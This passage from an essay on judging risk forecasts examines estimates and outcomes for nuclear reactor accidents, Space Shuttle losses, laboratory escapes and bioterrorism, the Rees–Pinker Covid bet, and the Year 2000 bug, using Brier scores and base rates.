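No American power reactor melted down in the next 20 years. This is only weak evidence against the higher estimate, because 20 years without a meltdown had a 55% chance if that estimate was exactly right and a 90% chance if Rasmussen's lower figure was. Someone who found the two estimates equally credible in 1986 should therefore have raised the lower one's probability from 50% to about 62% by 2006. Even 40 years without a meltdown would have had a 30% chance on the higher estimate.

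The risk may also have fallen after 1985. The article called for a fresh examination of every plant, and in 1988 the NRC told owners to search their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. If the repairs that followed reduced the risk, the years without such an accident are even weaker evidence against an estimate for the plants as they were in 1985.

A better objection is that nobody knew how well a few plants represented the rest. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry, compared risk studies for Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri, two plants of the same design. Some events were supposedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. Differences in operation might explain part of this gap, but the analysts' differing assumptions could easily explain much of it.

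### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's staff disagreed even more widely about the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. After Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman compared their estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential inquiry's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at that rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

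The range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, a base rate of about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

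Feynman made his own estimate for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period, as engineers fixed the early faults. He guessed that at least one unexpected problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, that meant a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that engineers had not solved. Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with management. Those at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, those at the company that made the engines 1 in 10,000, and NASA management 1 in 100,000.

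The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. If the risk was the same on every flight, the two main estimates give these chances:

| Outcome | If the risk was 1 in 100,000 | If the risk was 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The first 24 flights all return | 99.98% | 79% |
| At least one loss in the first 25 flights | 0.025% | 22% |
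| At least one loss in the 110 flights after Challenger | 0.11% | 67% |
| At least two losses in all 135 flights | about 1 in a million | 39% |

For the last row, the chance of at least two losses is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴, where *p* is the risk per flight. Feynman collected his estimates after the first accident, which may have made some engineers more pessimistic. The row for the 110 later flights avoids this problem and still strongly favours the engineers' estimates.

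Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of experience to calculate the risk at various points, and put it at 1 in 12 for the first flight. Orr (2015), in an analysis of the Shuttle's software, notes that NASA put the risk of a fatal software error during ascent at 1 in 600. That alone is more than 160 times the managers' figure for the total risk.

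Hamlin found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights. If it stayed at 1 in 12 per flight, NASA should have expected about two losses in that time, and had only a 12% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. The model's builders knew about both accidents, so its estimates cannot independently confirm that NASA was lucky. But they show how an estimate of 1 in 100 could fit the whole programme fairly well and still be far too low for the early flights. The risk fell mainly after the two accidents, when NASA knew what to fix, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

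### Why false reassurances last

The managers' estimate still looked plausible after 24 flights because safe flights were hardly evidence against it. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would be safe. A false alarm with a deadline is publicly proved wrong when the date passes, but a false reassurance usually has no deadline and looks correct until an accident happens. A collection of failed predictions will therefore leave out most false reassurances about technologies that happened not to fail.

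NASA also lowered its standards for the next launch because earlier flights had succeeded. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the solid rockets on some of those flights, although the seals were not designed to erode at all. Because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a new bridge has no safety factor if its expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, even if the bridge stays up.

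Rasmussen's team produced a much better risk estimate than NASA's managers did. The team published its reasoning, so critics could identify the weak parts, and the worldwide accident rate turned out to be about four times its estimate. The Shuttle's actual loss rate, 1 in 68 flights, was about 1,500 times the managers' figure, and Feynman found no sound calculation behind that figure. Both groups had reasons to want a low number. The Atomic Energy Commission had promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, and Feynman suspected that NASA's managers exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability, either to the public or among themselves.

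### What the models leave out

The two pumps in the earlier example failed together once in 10,000 attempts because they failed independently. If a flood or a damaged cable also disables both once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, 11 times as high. Adding a third pump would cut the risk of all the pumps failing independently to one in a million, but the total risk would still be about 1 in 1,000 because the same event would stop all three.

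On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the switchgear that distributed their power. Cooling failed, and three reactors melted down over the following days. An analyst who treated the generator failures as independent, or the three reactors as separate risks, would have greatly underestimated the chance of such an accident.

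Human action is harder to put into a tree. An analyst can estimate how often an operator skips a step in a procedure, but operators can also do things that no procedure calls for, and there is no complete list of those. At Three Mile Island, operators throttled pumps that were working properly. Benjamin and colleagues attribute Chernobyl to errors of this kind, which risk analyses of the time did not cover. At Fukushima, staff believed for hours that a backup cooling system on one reactor was running when it had largely stopped.

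Risk assessments omit some accidents and give others far too low a probability. Columbia burned up on re-entry because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. Benjamin recalculated the early Shuttle risks without what NASA had learned from the two accidents, and found that a detailed assessment before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk about five times too low. The Fukushima tsunami is a less clear case. Rasmussen's team had considered floods and earthquakes in the 1970s. In 2008 the plant's owner calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site, but did not see this as a reason to protect the plant immediately. Benjamin and colleagues class the accident as a known risk, but acknowledge that others would say people had underappreciated it.

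They suggest adding a margin for whatever the trees omit, and their figures show how large it might need to be. Early in a programme, total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers had developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. For the Delta rocket, total risk was close to the known risk, because its engineers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

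## Engineered organisms, laboratory escapes and bioterrorism, 1974 to 2021

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were. They worried about bacteria with new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and about genes from tumour viruses inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Their letter to the journal Science contained no probability or date.

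Most researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mainly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed suite with filtered air. NIH banned some experiments, and for the riskier ones it permitted, it also required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

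Almost none of the warnings gave a date. In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, one of the fiercest critics, warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life". That is a reason for caution, but nobody can score it as a prediction because it has no date.

Researchers could still test some of the fears. In 1975 volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which disappeared from their guts within days. NIH scientists later put the complete genome of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into the same strain. Mice that swallowed or were injected with the live bacteria did not catch the virus. The experiment covered one virus in one weakened bacterial strain, but it was close to the case that had worried Berg most.

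### Containment or low risk?

No known epidemic has come from recombinant bacteria. The precautions might have prevented one, which would make the warnings of 1974 self-defeating predictions, or the danger might have been small all along. The later history gives some support to the second explanation. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared as the rules were relaxed and the number of laboratories grew.

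The absence of an epidemic from 1980 to 2020 would be weak evidence of low risk if we counted only years, because an epidemic with a 2% chance of happening each year has a 44% chance of not happening in 41 years. Counting laboratories as well as years makes the evidence much stronger. Even if only 1,000 laboratories did such work, which is surely too few, they would have accumulated 41,000 laboratory-years. If each laboratory had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an epidemic in any year, the chance of no epidemic at all would be under 2%. For routine work with weakened bacteria, low risk is therefore a better explanation than luck.

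A good safety record for ordinary gene splicing is little evidence that work kept under strict containment is safe, or that experiments that make a dangerous virus worse are. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding one gene to mousepox had unexpectedly enabled it to kill many vaccinated mice. Rees describes how a Dutch group and an American group showed in 2011 that it was surprisingly easy to make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. The US government stopped funding experiments of this type in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017.

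### A terrorist attack by the end of 2013

After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, officials shifted their attention from accidents to deliberate attacks. Congress set up a commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. In its December 2008 report, *World at Risk*, the commission judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless governments acted decisively and urgently. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

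This prediction was unusually well specified, with an event, a deadline and at least a minimum probability, but it lacked a clear threshold for how large an attack had to be. In the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, pointed out that the government estimate behind the judgement allowed for a single letter bomb that might kill one or several people. Graham answered that the anthrax letters had killed only five people but had cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. That is a fair argument for taking small attacks seriously, but most readers will have taken "weapon of mass destruction" to mean something larger.

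Three sets of events in 2013 show how much depends on the definition.

| Event | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, April | Prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, which in US criminal law includes ordinary bombs | The commission was worried about nuclear and biological weapons |
| Letters containing ricin, sent to President Obama and other officials, April and May | Ricin is a poison from castor beans, and US law treats it as a biological toxin | Nobody died, and both senders were trying to frame someone they knew |
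| Sarin attacks in Syria | They killed hundreds of people, and the Syrian government blamed rebels | Sarin is a chemical weapon, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army |

On the ordinary reading, the prediction failed. The ricin letters come closest to meeting Sokolski's low threshold, but they fit better with private feuds than with terrorism. The commission never said how far above 50% "more likely than not" was. If it meant 51%, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.26, and the failure is little evidence of poor judgement. If it meant 70%, the score is 0.49.

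The number was also high compared with the historical record in 2008. A 50% chance over five years requires a risk of about 13% a year. Two biological attacks had clearly harmed people in the previous 34 years: the anthrax letters, and the 1984 poisoning of salad bars in Oregon by followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. That is a rate of about 6% a year, or 26% over five years. The commission therefore needed evidence that the risk had at least doubled, even if the Oregon food poisoning counts as the kind of attack it predicted.

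The WMD Commission's progress report, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), gave four grounds for its forecast: terrorists were trying to get weapons of mass destruction, the weapons suited their tactics, their networks had global reach, and the spread of nuclear material and biotechnology was giving them more opportunities. All four are reasons to worry, but none indicates how often attacks would occur. The commission also wrote that developing and using bioweapons was well within al-Qaeda's capabilities, but in the next sentence made that depend on the group recruiting skilled bioscientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money, but when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, and no one is known to have fallen ill.

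The prediction was conditional on governments failing to act, and by Graham and Talent's own account that condition still held in January 2010, almost four years before the deadline. They gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and wrote that the risk had kept growing. This weakens the argument that the warning prevented an attack by prompting governments to act. They also wrote that an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life" in democracies was likely within a very few years. That version set a far higher threshold than a letter bomb, and nothing resembling it happened by the end of 2013.

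### An 80% chance of an escape

Berg returned to the subject in 2012, when he complained in *Science* that the debate over bird flu experiments had paid too little attention to accidents. He cited a calculation by Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Edward Sylvester, who taught science journalism at Arizona State University. They restated it in HuffPost's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*. With 42 laboratories studying potential pandemic pathogens, they wrote, there was an 80% chance that at least one such pathogen would escape within 12.8 years. They used the term for highly contagious, highly deadly pathogens that were not circulating among people, such as the SARS virus.

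An escape rate of 0.3% per laboratory per year reproduces the 80% figure. Forty-two laboratories working for 12.8 years make about 538 laboratory-years. The chance of no escape in that time is 0.997⁵³⁸, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one is about 80%.

The result then depends on the rate. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, derived a slightly lower rate from a report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Between 2004 and 2010, four staff infections went undetected or unreported at the time in American laboratories registered to hold dangerous agents. An average of 292 registered laboratories over seven years gives 2,044 laboratory-years, and 4 ÷ 2,044 is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They considered this an underestimate because all four infections came from one class of laboratory, while the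 2,044 laboratory-years covered three.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch bird flu experiments, cited his laboratory's many precautions and put the risk of an escape at one in ten million per worker per year, according to Klotz (2015) in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*. With ten workers, the risk for the laboratory would be one in a million a year, 2,000 times lower than the CDC figure. In its first assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, the Department of Homeland Security put the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years, or 2.4% a year.

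| Escape rate per laboratory per year | Basis | Chance of an escape from 42 laboratories in 12.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Fouchier, for his own laboratory | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | CDC infection reports | 66% |
| 0.3% | Rate that reproduces the 2012 estimate | 80% |
| 2.4% | First assessment for Kansas | Almost certain |

Fouchier could fairly object that an average over hundreds of laboratories is a poor guide to the risk at one with exceptional precautions. But nobody can check a rate of one in a million per laboratory per year from experience, since a thousand such laboratories would have to run for a thousand years before we should expect one escape. A figure that low has to come from multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, and it will be badly wrong if they can fail together, as the reactors' emergency generators did at Fukushima. The Department of Homeland Security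 later cut its Kansas estimate to 0.11% over 50 years. A committee of the National Research Council rejected the new number, partly because the analysts had mishandled dependencies between failures and assumed unrealistically low rates of human error.

Klotz (2019) wrote in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* that incidents that could have exposed people to pathogens happen frequently, even in high-security laboratories. In 2014 the CDC admitted that its staff had taken a dangerous strain of anthrax out of containment and had sent H5N1 bird flu out of its laboratories. Klotz and Sylvester had a reason to prefer high estimates because they wanted to ban the bird flu research, and Fouchier had a reason to prefer low ones.

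### An escape is not a pandemic

Klotz and Sylvester counted an escape whenever an infected worker left the laboratory without anyone noticing or reporting the infection. The CDC's list of dangerous agents includes the bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularaemia, which almost never pass from one person to another. An infection with either counts as an escape by their definition but can't start a pandemic.

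For contagious flu viruses, they put the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic at between 1% and 30%. The chance depended on how many people each patient infected (1.4 to 3.0 on average), the worker's journeys on public transport, and how quickly the authorities quarantined contacts. At an escape rate of 0.3% across the 42 laboratories, that range gives a 1.6% to 38% chance of a pandemic over the 12.8 years, well below the 80% chance of at least one escape.

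In 2014 they published a worst case for ten laboratories working on contagious bird flu for ten years. If each laboratory has a 2.4% chance of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape is 91%. They multiplied this by a 30% chance that an escape causes a pandemic and got 27%. But this counts only one escape, when we should expect 2.4 at that rate, each with its own 30% risk. The chance of at least one pandemic is then 1 − (1 − 0.024 × 0.3)¹⁰⁰, or about 51%. With their lowest figures, a 0.2% chance of escape and a 1% chance that it causes a pandemic, the result is only 0.2%. The results therefore differ by a factor of more than 250 across their range of inputs.

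The 12.8 years ended in about 2025, and the original prediction is still hard to score. No publicly confirmed escape fits it. In December 2021 a researcher in a high-security laboratory in Taiwan caught Covid-19 at work and went home infected, though nobody else is known to have caught it from her. By then the virus was circulating worldwide, so it no longer met the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. If Covid-19 itself came from a laboratory, the prediction came true within eight years. Because Klotz and Sylvester included infections that nobody notices, a lack of reports does not prove that the prediction failed. Even if their estimate was right, there was a 20% chance that the prediction would not come true in that time.

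### Escapes that did happen

The SARS virus killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003 before health workers stopped it. Within a year it had infected laboratory staff in three places. A student in Singapore caught it in September 2003 and a researcher in Taiwan in December, and neither passed it on. In Beijing, at least two researchers caught it in early 2004. One infected her nurse and her mother, who died, and the outbreak reached nine cases before quarantine ended it.

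Klotz and Sylvester thought their estimate of 0.2% per laboratory per year was consistent with these escapes. That can be true only as an average over many years, because at that rate three escapes in one year would imply about 1,500 laboratories. The risk was probably far higher at first, when many laboratories had just started to work with an unfamiliar virus. No one has reported a similar escape of that virus since 2004. The Space Shuttle's risk was also highest on its early flights, so it is wrong in both cases to assume a constant risk, even though doing so simplifies the calculation.

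In 2007, the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England that housed a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer. It probably leaked from old drains, and it reached eight farms. The escape was good evidence that physical containment can fail, but the virus mainly affects livestock and posed no real danger to people.

The most important case, and the most uncertain, is the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 1977. The virus was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s. Flu viruses normally change a great deal in 25 years, so this one had probably been in a freezer. Klotz and Sylvester list it as a laboratory escape, while other scientists think a vaccine trial went wrong. Either origin would make the pandemic man-made, though it was fairly mild.

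Investigators could trace the viruses at Pirbright and in 1977 because they matched old strains that laboratories were known to have kept. They can't match a new virus this way unless the laboratory that held it discloses it or someone opens its records. The list of known escapes is therefore a minimum, and the missing ones most likely involve viruses that nobody outside a laboratory had seen.

### The wager between Rees and Pinker

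Martin Rees had predicted on the Long Bets website that bioterror or an accidental "bioerror" would cause a million casualties, and in 2017 Steven Pinker bet $400 against it. For Rees to win, a single event had to cause all the casualties within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020.

Rees based his prediction on the number of people who would be able to cause a biological disaster by 2020, which Ridley quotes him as putting at thousands or even millions. He worried about organised terrorists, but also about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. He expected regulation to work about as well as the drug laws. Some colleagues who knew more biology than he did thought a catastrophe was even more likely. Part of his premise held up, since a Canadian team reported in 2018 that it had built the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which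 implied that somebody could build smallpox too. More recent predictions of attacks planned with the help of AI are based on the same worry about capable individuals.

Pinker replied that an attack takes more than the ability to do harm. Very few people want to kill at random, he argued, or such attacks would happen in every city every day, and only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a germ. He added that complicated plots tend to go wrong, that people overrate dangers they can easily picture, that pessimists get credit for being serious, and that extreme events without a precedent are unlikely. The precedents he cited were small: the salad bar poisonings in Oregon, the anthrax letters, and a 1979 leak from a Soviet weapons plant that killed at least 66 people.

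These arguments are much stronger against bioterror than against bioerror, because the number of would-be mass killers has no bearing on laboratory accidents. If the 1977 influenza counts as a bioerror, there had been one man-made pandemic in about half a century when Rees made his prediction. That is a rate of about 2% a year, which implies a roughly 30% chance of another in the 18 years to his deadline, though it might not have met his threshold. One disputed event is a very weak basis for estimating a rate, but the estimate makes Rees's prediction look less extreme than Pinker suggested.

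The detailed terms defined how to count casualties. The figure would be the highest one from the World Health Organization (WHO), the CDC or a British health agency. It would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and it would exclude indirect deaths. The terms included no method for establishing that an event was a bioerror. Both men had prepared to argue about the size of a disaster, and Pinker later admitted that neither had expected the cause to be so unclear.

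Covid-19 easily passed the bet's threshold in the second half of 2020 on deaths alone. Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June and another 1.4 million by December. When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts believed that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees records that he and Pinker agreed at once to wait, because they couldn't dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In June 2021 they wrote that the bet might never be settled.

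In 2022 they agreed on the substitute test that eventually settled the bet. Rees would win if two of 11 named public health agencies had backed a laboratory origin by the end of 2024. Ridley went through the list shortly before the deadline. Most of the agencies had expressed no view, China's was not going to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. On Metaculus, 588 forecasters answered a question with the same terms, and their final community estimate was a 1% chance that the condition would be met, which correctly anticipated the agencies' silence.

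Pinker therefore won, although he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60% and Rees had also told Ridley that the odds had shifted toward one. The substitute made it possible to settle the bet by measuring whether public health agencies would commit to a position.

### Where Covid-19 came from

The evidence for an animal origin centres on a market in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals. Many of the earliest known patients lived or worked nearby, and investigators found traces of the virus on stalls that also carried genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The first SARS virus reached people through the wildlife trade. Sceptics answer that doctors may have found cases near the market because they were looking there, and that nobody has found an infected animal.

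Supporters of a laboratory origin point out that Covid-19 was first detected in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology held one of the world's largest collections of related bat viruses. In 2018 the institute was a partner in a proposal to insert a furin cleavage site, which helps a virus enter human cells, into viruses like these. The Covid-19 virus has such a site, and none of its known close relatives does. However, the American agency that received the proposal refused to fund it, similar sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses, and no one has shown that the institute had the virus or a close ancestor of it before the outbreak.

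Official bodies still disagree about the origin of SARS-CoV-2. In June 2025, the WHO published its scientific advisory group's conclusions. The group found that most of the available evidence supports an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses must remain on the table, Global News reported. Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members repeated their view in Nature's *COVID's origins* in 2026. China has not given the group the early patient data and laboratory records it requested.

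The US government now favours a laboratory origin for COVID-19. Klepper's *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (2025) reports that the CIA, previously undecided, adopted that view in January 2025 with low confidence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents it as the true origin. *Press Releases 2026* (2026), from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, calls work at the Wuhan institute "widely viewed as the source" of an accidental leak. That phrase overstates the agreement, since The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* describes the American agencies as still divided. The article also mentions a government laboratory's assessment from May 2020 that gave equal weight to the laboratory and natural-origin theories.

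Superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, lean instead towards a natural origin for the virus. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* announced that the blog's writer had won $250,000 on a bet about them. They still favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as two years earlier. He admitted that he had been betting at least as much on people's reluctance to change their minds as on the virus.

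### Scoring a prediction when the cause is unknown

A reader can calculate an expected Brier score even if the cause remains uncertain. Let *q* be the probability that Covid-19 came from a laboratory and *p* the probability that a forecaster gave to Rees's event. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². With Pinker's *q* of 60%, a forecaster who said 90% scores 0.33 and one who said 10% scores 0.49, so the more alarmed forecaster does better. If the reader instead puts *q* at 20%, the scores are 0.65 and 0.17, and the less alarmed forecaster does better. The ranking therefore depends on the reader's estimate of *q*, which has nothing to do with the forecasters' skill.

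Rees could have split his prediction in two. The first part would have been that a new infectious disease would kill a million people within six months, by the same deadline. That came true, and it could have been judged without knowing the cause. The second would have been that, if such a pandemic came, a named body would attribute it to a laboratory or an attack by a later date. Splitting the prediction would not have revealed where the virus came from, but Rees would have won the bet on the size of the disaster, which mattered most to governments deciding how many masks and vaccines to buy. Pinker, however, would have refused that bet. He and Rees both regarded natural pandemics as an ever-present threat, and he took the wager only because it excluded them.

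## The Year 2000 computer bug, 1993 to 2000

People knew the cause and date of the Year 2000 bug years in advance, whereas Rees and Pinker could not establish what had caused their disaster. Yet people still argue about whether so little happened because the forecasters had exaggerated the danger or because the repairs they called for had removed it.

Programmers had understood the bug since at least the 1970s. The consultant Peter de Jager drew wider attention to it in September 1993 with "Doomsday 2000", an article in the trade newspaper Computerworld. By the end of 1999, companies and governments had spent roughly $300 billion to $500 billion on the bug, though nobody kept good accounts.

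### How two missing digits cause a failure

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1995 became 95. This saved expensive memory in the 1960s, and few programmers expected their programs to still be in use in 2000. In 1999, a program could correctly calculate the age of a child born in 1995 as 99 − 95 = 4. In 2000, the calculation became 00 − 95 = −95, and a program that ignored the minus sign would give the child's age as 95. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an error of this kind at the German Opera in Berlin, where the payroll system denied some parents a family subsidy because their children seemed too old.

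Programmers had two main ways to fix the bug. They could expand every stored year to four digits, which was thorough but slow, or add a rule to treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. With that rule, the calculation becomes 2000 − 1995 = 5. The second method was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem until the end of the chosen period.

Some programs would fail well before 2000 because they calculated future dates. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, was working for a bank in 1986 when his manager noticed that its new accounting package used two-digit years. The manager warned that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the end of 1999, followed by 90-day deposits and finally ordinary accounts. The bank refused to change its plans, the manager resigned, and the bank later spent heavily on repairs.

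Engineers were more afraid of embedded systems, the microprocessors inside lifts, pumps, alarms and production lines, than of accounting programs, which at least had code that somebody could read. Thomas cites a British government estimate that there were about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996 and that about 5% failed tests for the fault in 1997. One oil company had more than 40,000 on its offshore platforms. Owners often had no documentation for the programs and could not easily tell whether a device used the date at all. A backup gave little protection because it usually had the same design and would fail at the same time.

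A computer date error had already shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment on the last day of 1996, a leap year. The plant's controllers subtracted the number of the day, 366, from 366, and their program could not handle a result of zero.

But the largest fears came from multiplying a huge number of chips by a failure rate that few people had measured. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). With 7 billion chips, the projected rate implies 140 million to 210 million failures, and the revised rate about 70,000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the auspices of the United Nations, found that a "failure"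 in such equipment often gave managers incorrect information but didn't interrupt service.

### From social collapse to a few glitches

Some forecasters, such as the Christian fundamentalist Gary North, expected the end of modern society. The economist Quiggin notes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that many such writers thought a better and simpler society would follow. Anderson was not a doomsayer, but in 1996 he bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because of the possibility of chaos.

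Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities in New York, made the best-known numerical prediction. In July 1998 he put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998). He thought it could be at least as bad as the 1973–74 recession, and that the US economy could shrink by 5% over 12 to 24 months from late 1999. Two months earlier he had forecast a fall of 3.7% and a collapse of essential government services, including air traffic control, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Y2K Stimulus*.

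Yardeni admitted in January 2000 that he had been wrong, and the US economy grew by about 4% that year. His 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49. A recession did begin in March 2001, within the period he had described, so a bet on any recession by the end of 2001 would have paid out. But the recession was mild and followed a collapse in the price of technology shares, whereas Yardeni had predicted a severe one caused by computer failures.

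At a conference in 1998, a medical expert predicted that the bug would cause 600 to 1,500 deaths in Britain, Grey reported in *UK hospitals blame companies for being slow to issue millennium compliance statements*. HSJ's *Year 2000 and Healthcare Computing* attributes the upper figure to Mike Smith, a professor of general practice in London. Smith stressed that computers would not kill all these patients directly. This made the prediction more plausible but much harder to check, since somebody would have had to decide which deaths to blame on the bug. No toll of that size came to light.

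Officials became calmer as the date approached. In February 1999 the Senate committee wrote in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that more than 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized firms had not yet addressed the problem. It added that the biggest effects might be abroad. Dorobek (1999), in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*, reported that the federal government had repaired 99% of its most important systems by November. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported that President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns" at the time. Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession* quoted his adviser John Koskinen, who cited a consensus among economists that the bug would cost the United States only 0.2% or 0.3% of its output.

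Officials remained worried about countries that had started preparing late. That same month Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. But from September 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted few if any serious disruptions anywhere.

A few sceptics, including Quiggin and the journalist Stewart Fist, had argued throughout that the problem was exaggerated. In September 1999 Quiggin published an article headlined "Y2K bug may never bite". He accepted that some critical systems needed repair, but thought most organisations should simply fix programs when they failed.

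By the end of 1999, both officials and sceptics expected a quiet New Year in the United States and Australia, so a quiet New Year there could not show who was right. They disagreed about what would happen to schools, small firms and whole countries that had done little to prepare.

### Anderson's four probabilities

Anderson's forecast is unusual because he gave a probability for each of several outcomes, including an uneventful one. In July 1998 he spoke to representatives of Cambridge's departments and colleges, who had to decide how seriously to prepare. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), he described his view as fairly typical of engineers working on the problem at the time.

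He gave a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banks, and a 15% chance of lesser disruption, such as the loss of local utilities in some parts of the country. He gave a 60% chance of indirect effects from business failures abroad, such as a shortage of memory chips, and a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy. He also noticed that Cambridge's water company was spending about £30 million on the bug, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1% of that, and he doubted that their equipment differed so much.

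Anderson's probabilities add up to 100%, so it is reasonable to treat the outcomes as mutually exclusive, although he did not say they were. The last outcome best fits what happened. With four outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the actual results, as in Brier's original version.

| Outcome | Probability | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
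| Serious national disruption | 5% | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Lesser disruption | 15% | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Indirect effects from abroad | 60% | 0 | 0.36 |
| No measurable damage | 20% | 1 | 0.64 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.025 |

Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a 25% chance would have scored 3 × 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.75. Anderson's score of about 1.03 is worse. But he had given the actual outcome a one-in-five chance, so his score is only weak evidence that his probabilities were unreasonable.

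Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 60% he gave to trouble abroad. On whether Britain would suffer direct disruption, he gave a total of 20%, which scores 0.04 on the ordinary two-way scale. The University needed that number most, because it had to decide whether to plan for a term without electricity. (Anderson pointed out that it could send students home and teach in the summer, as it had during outbreaks of plague.)

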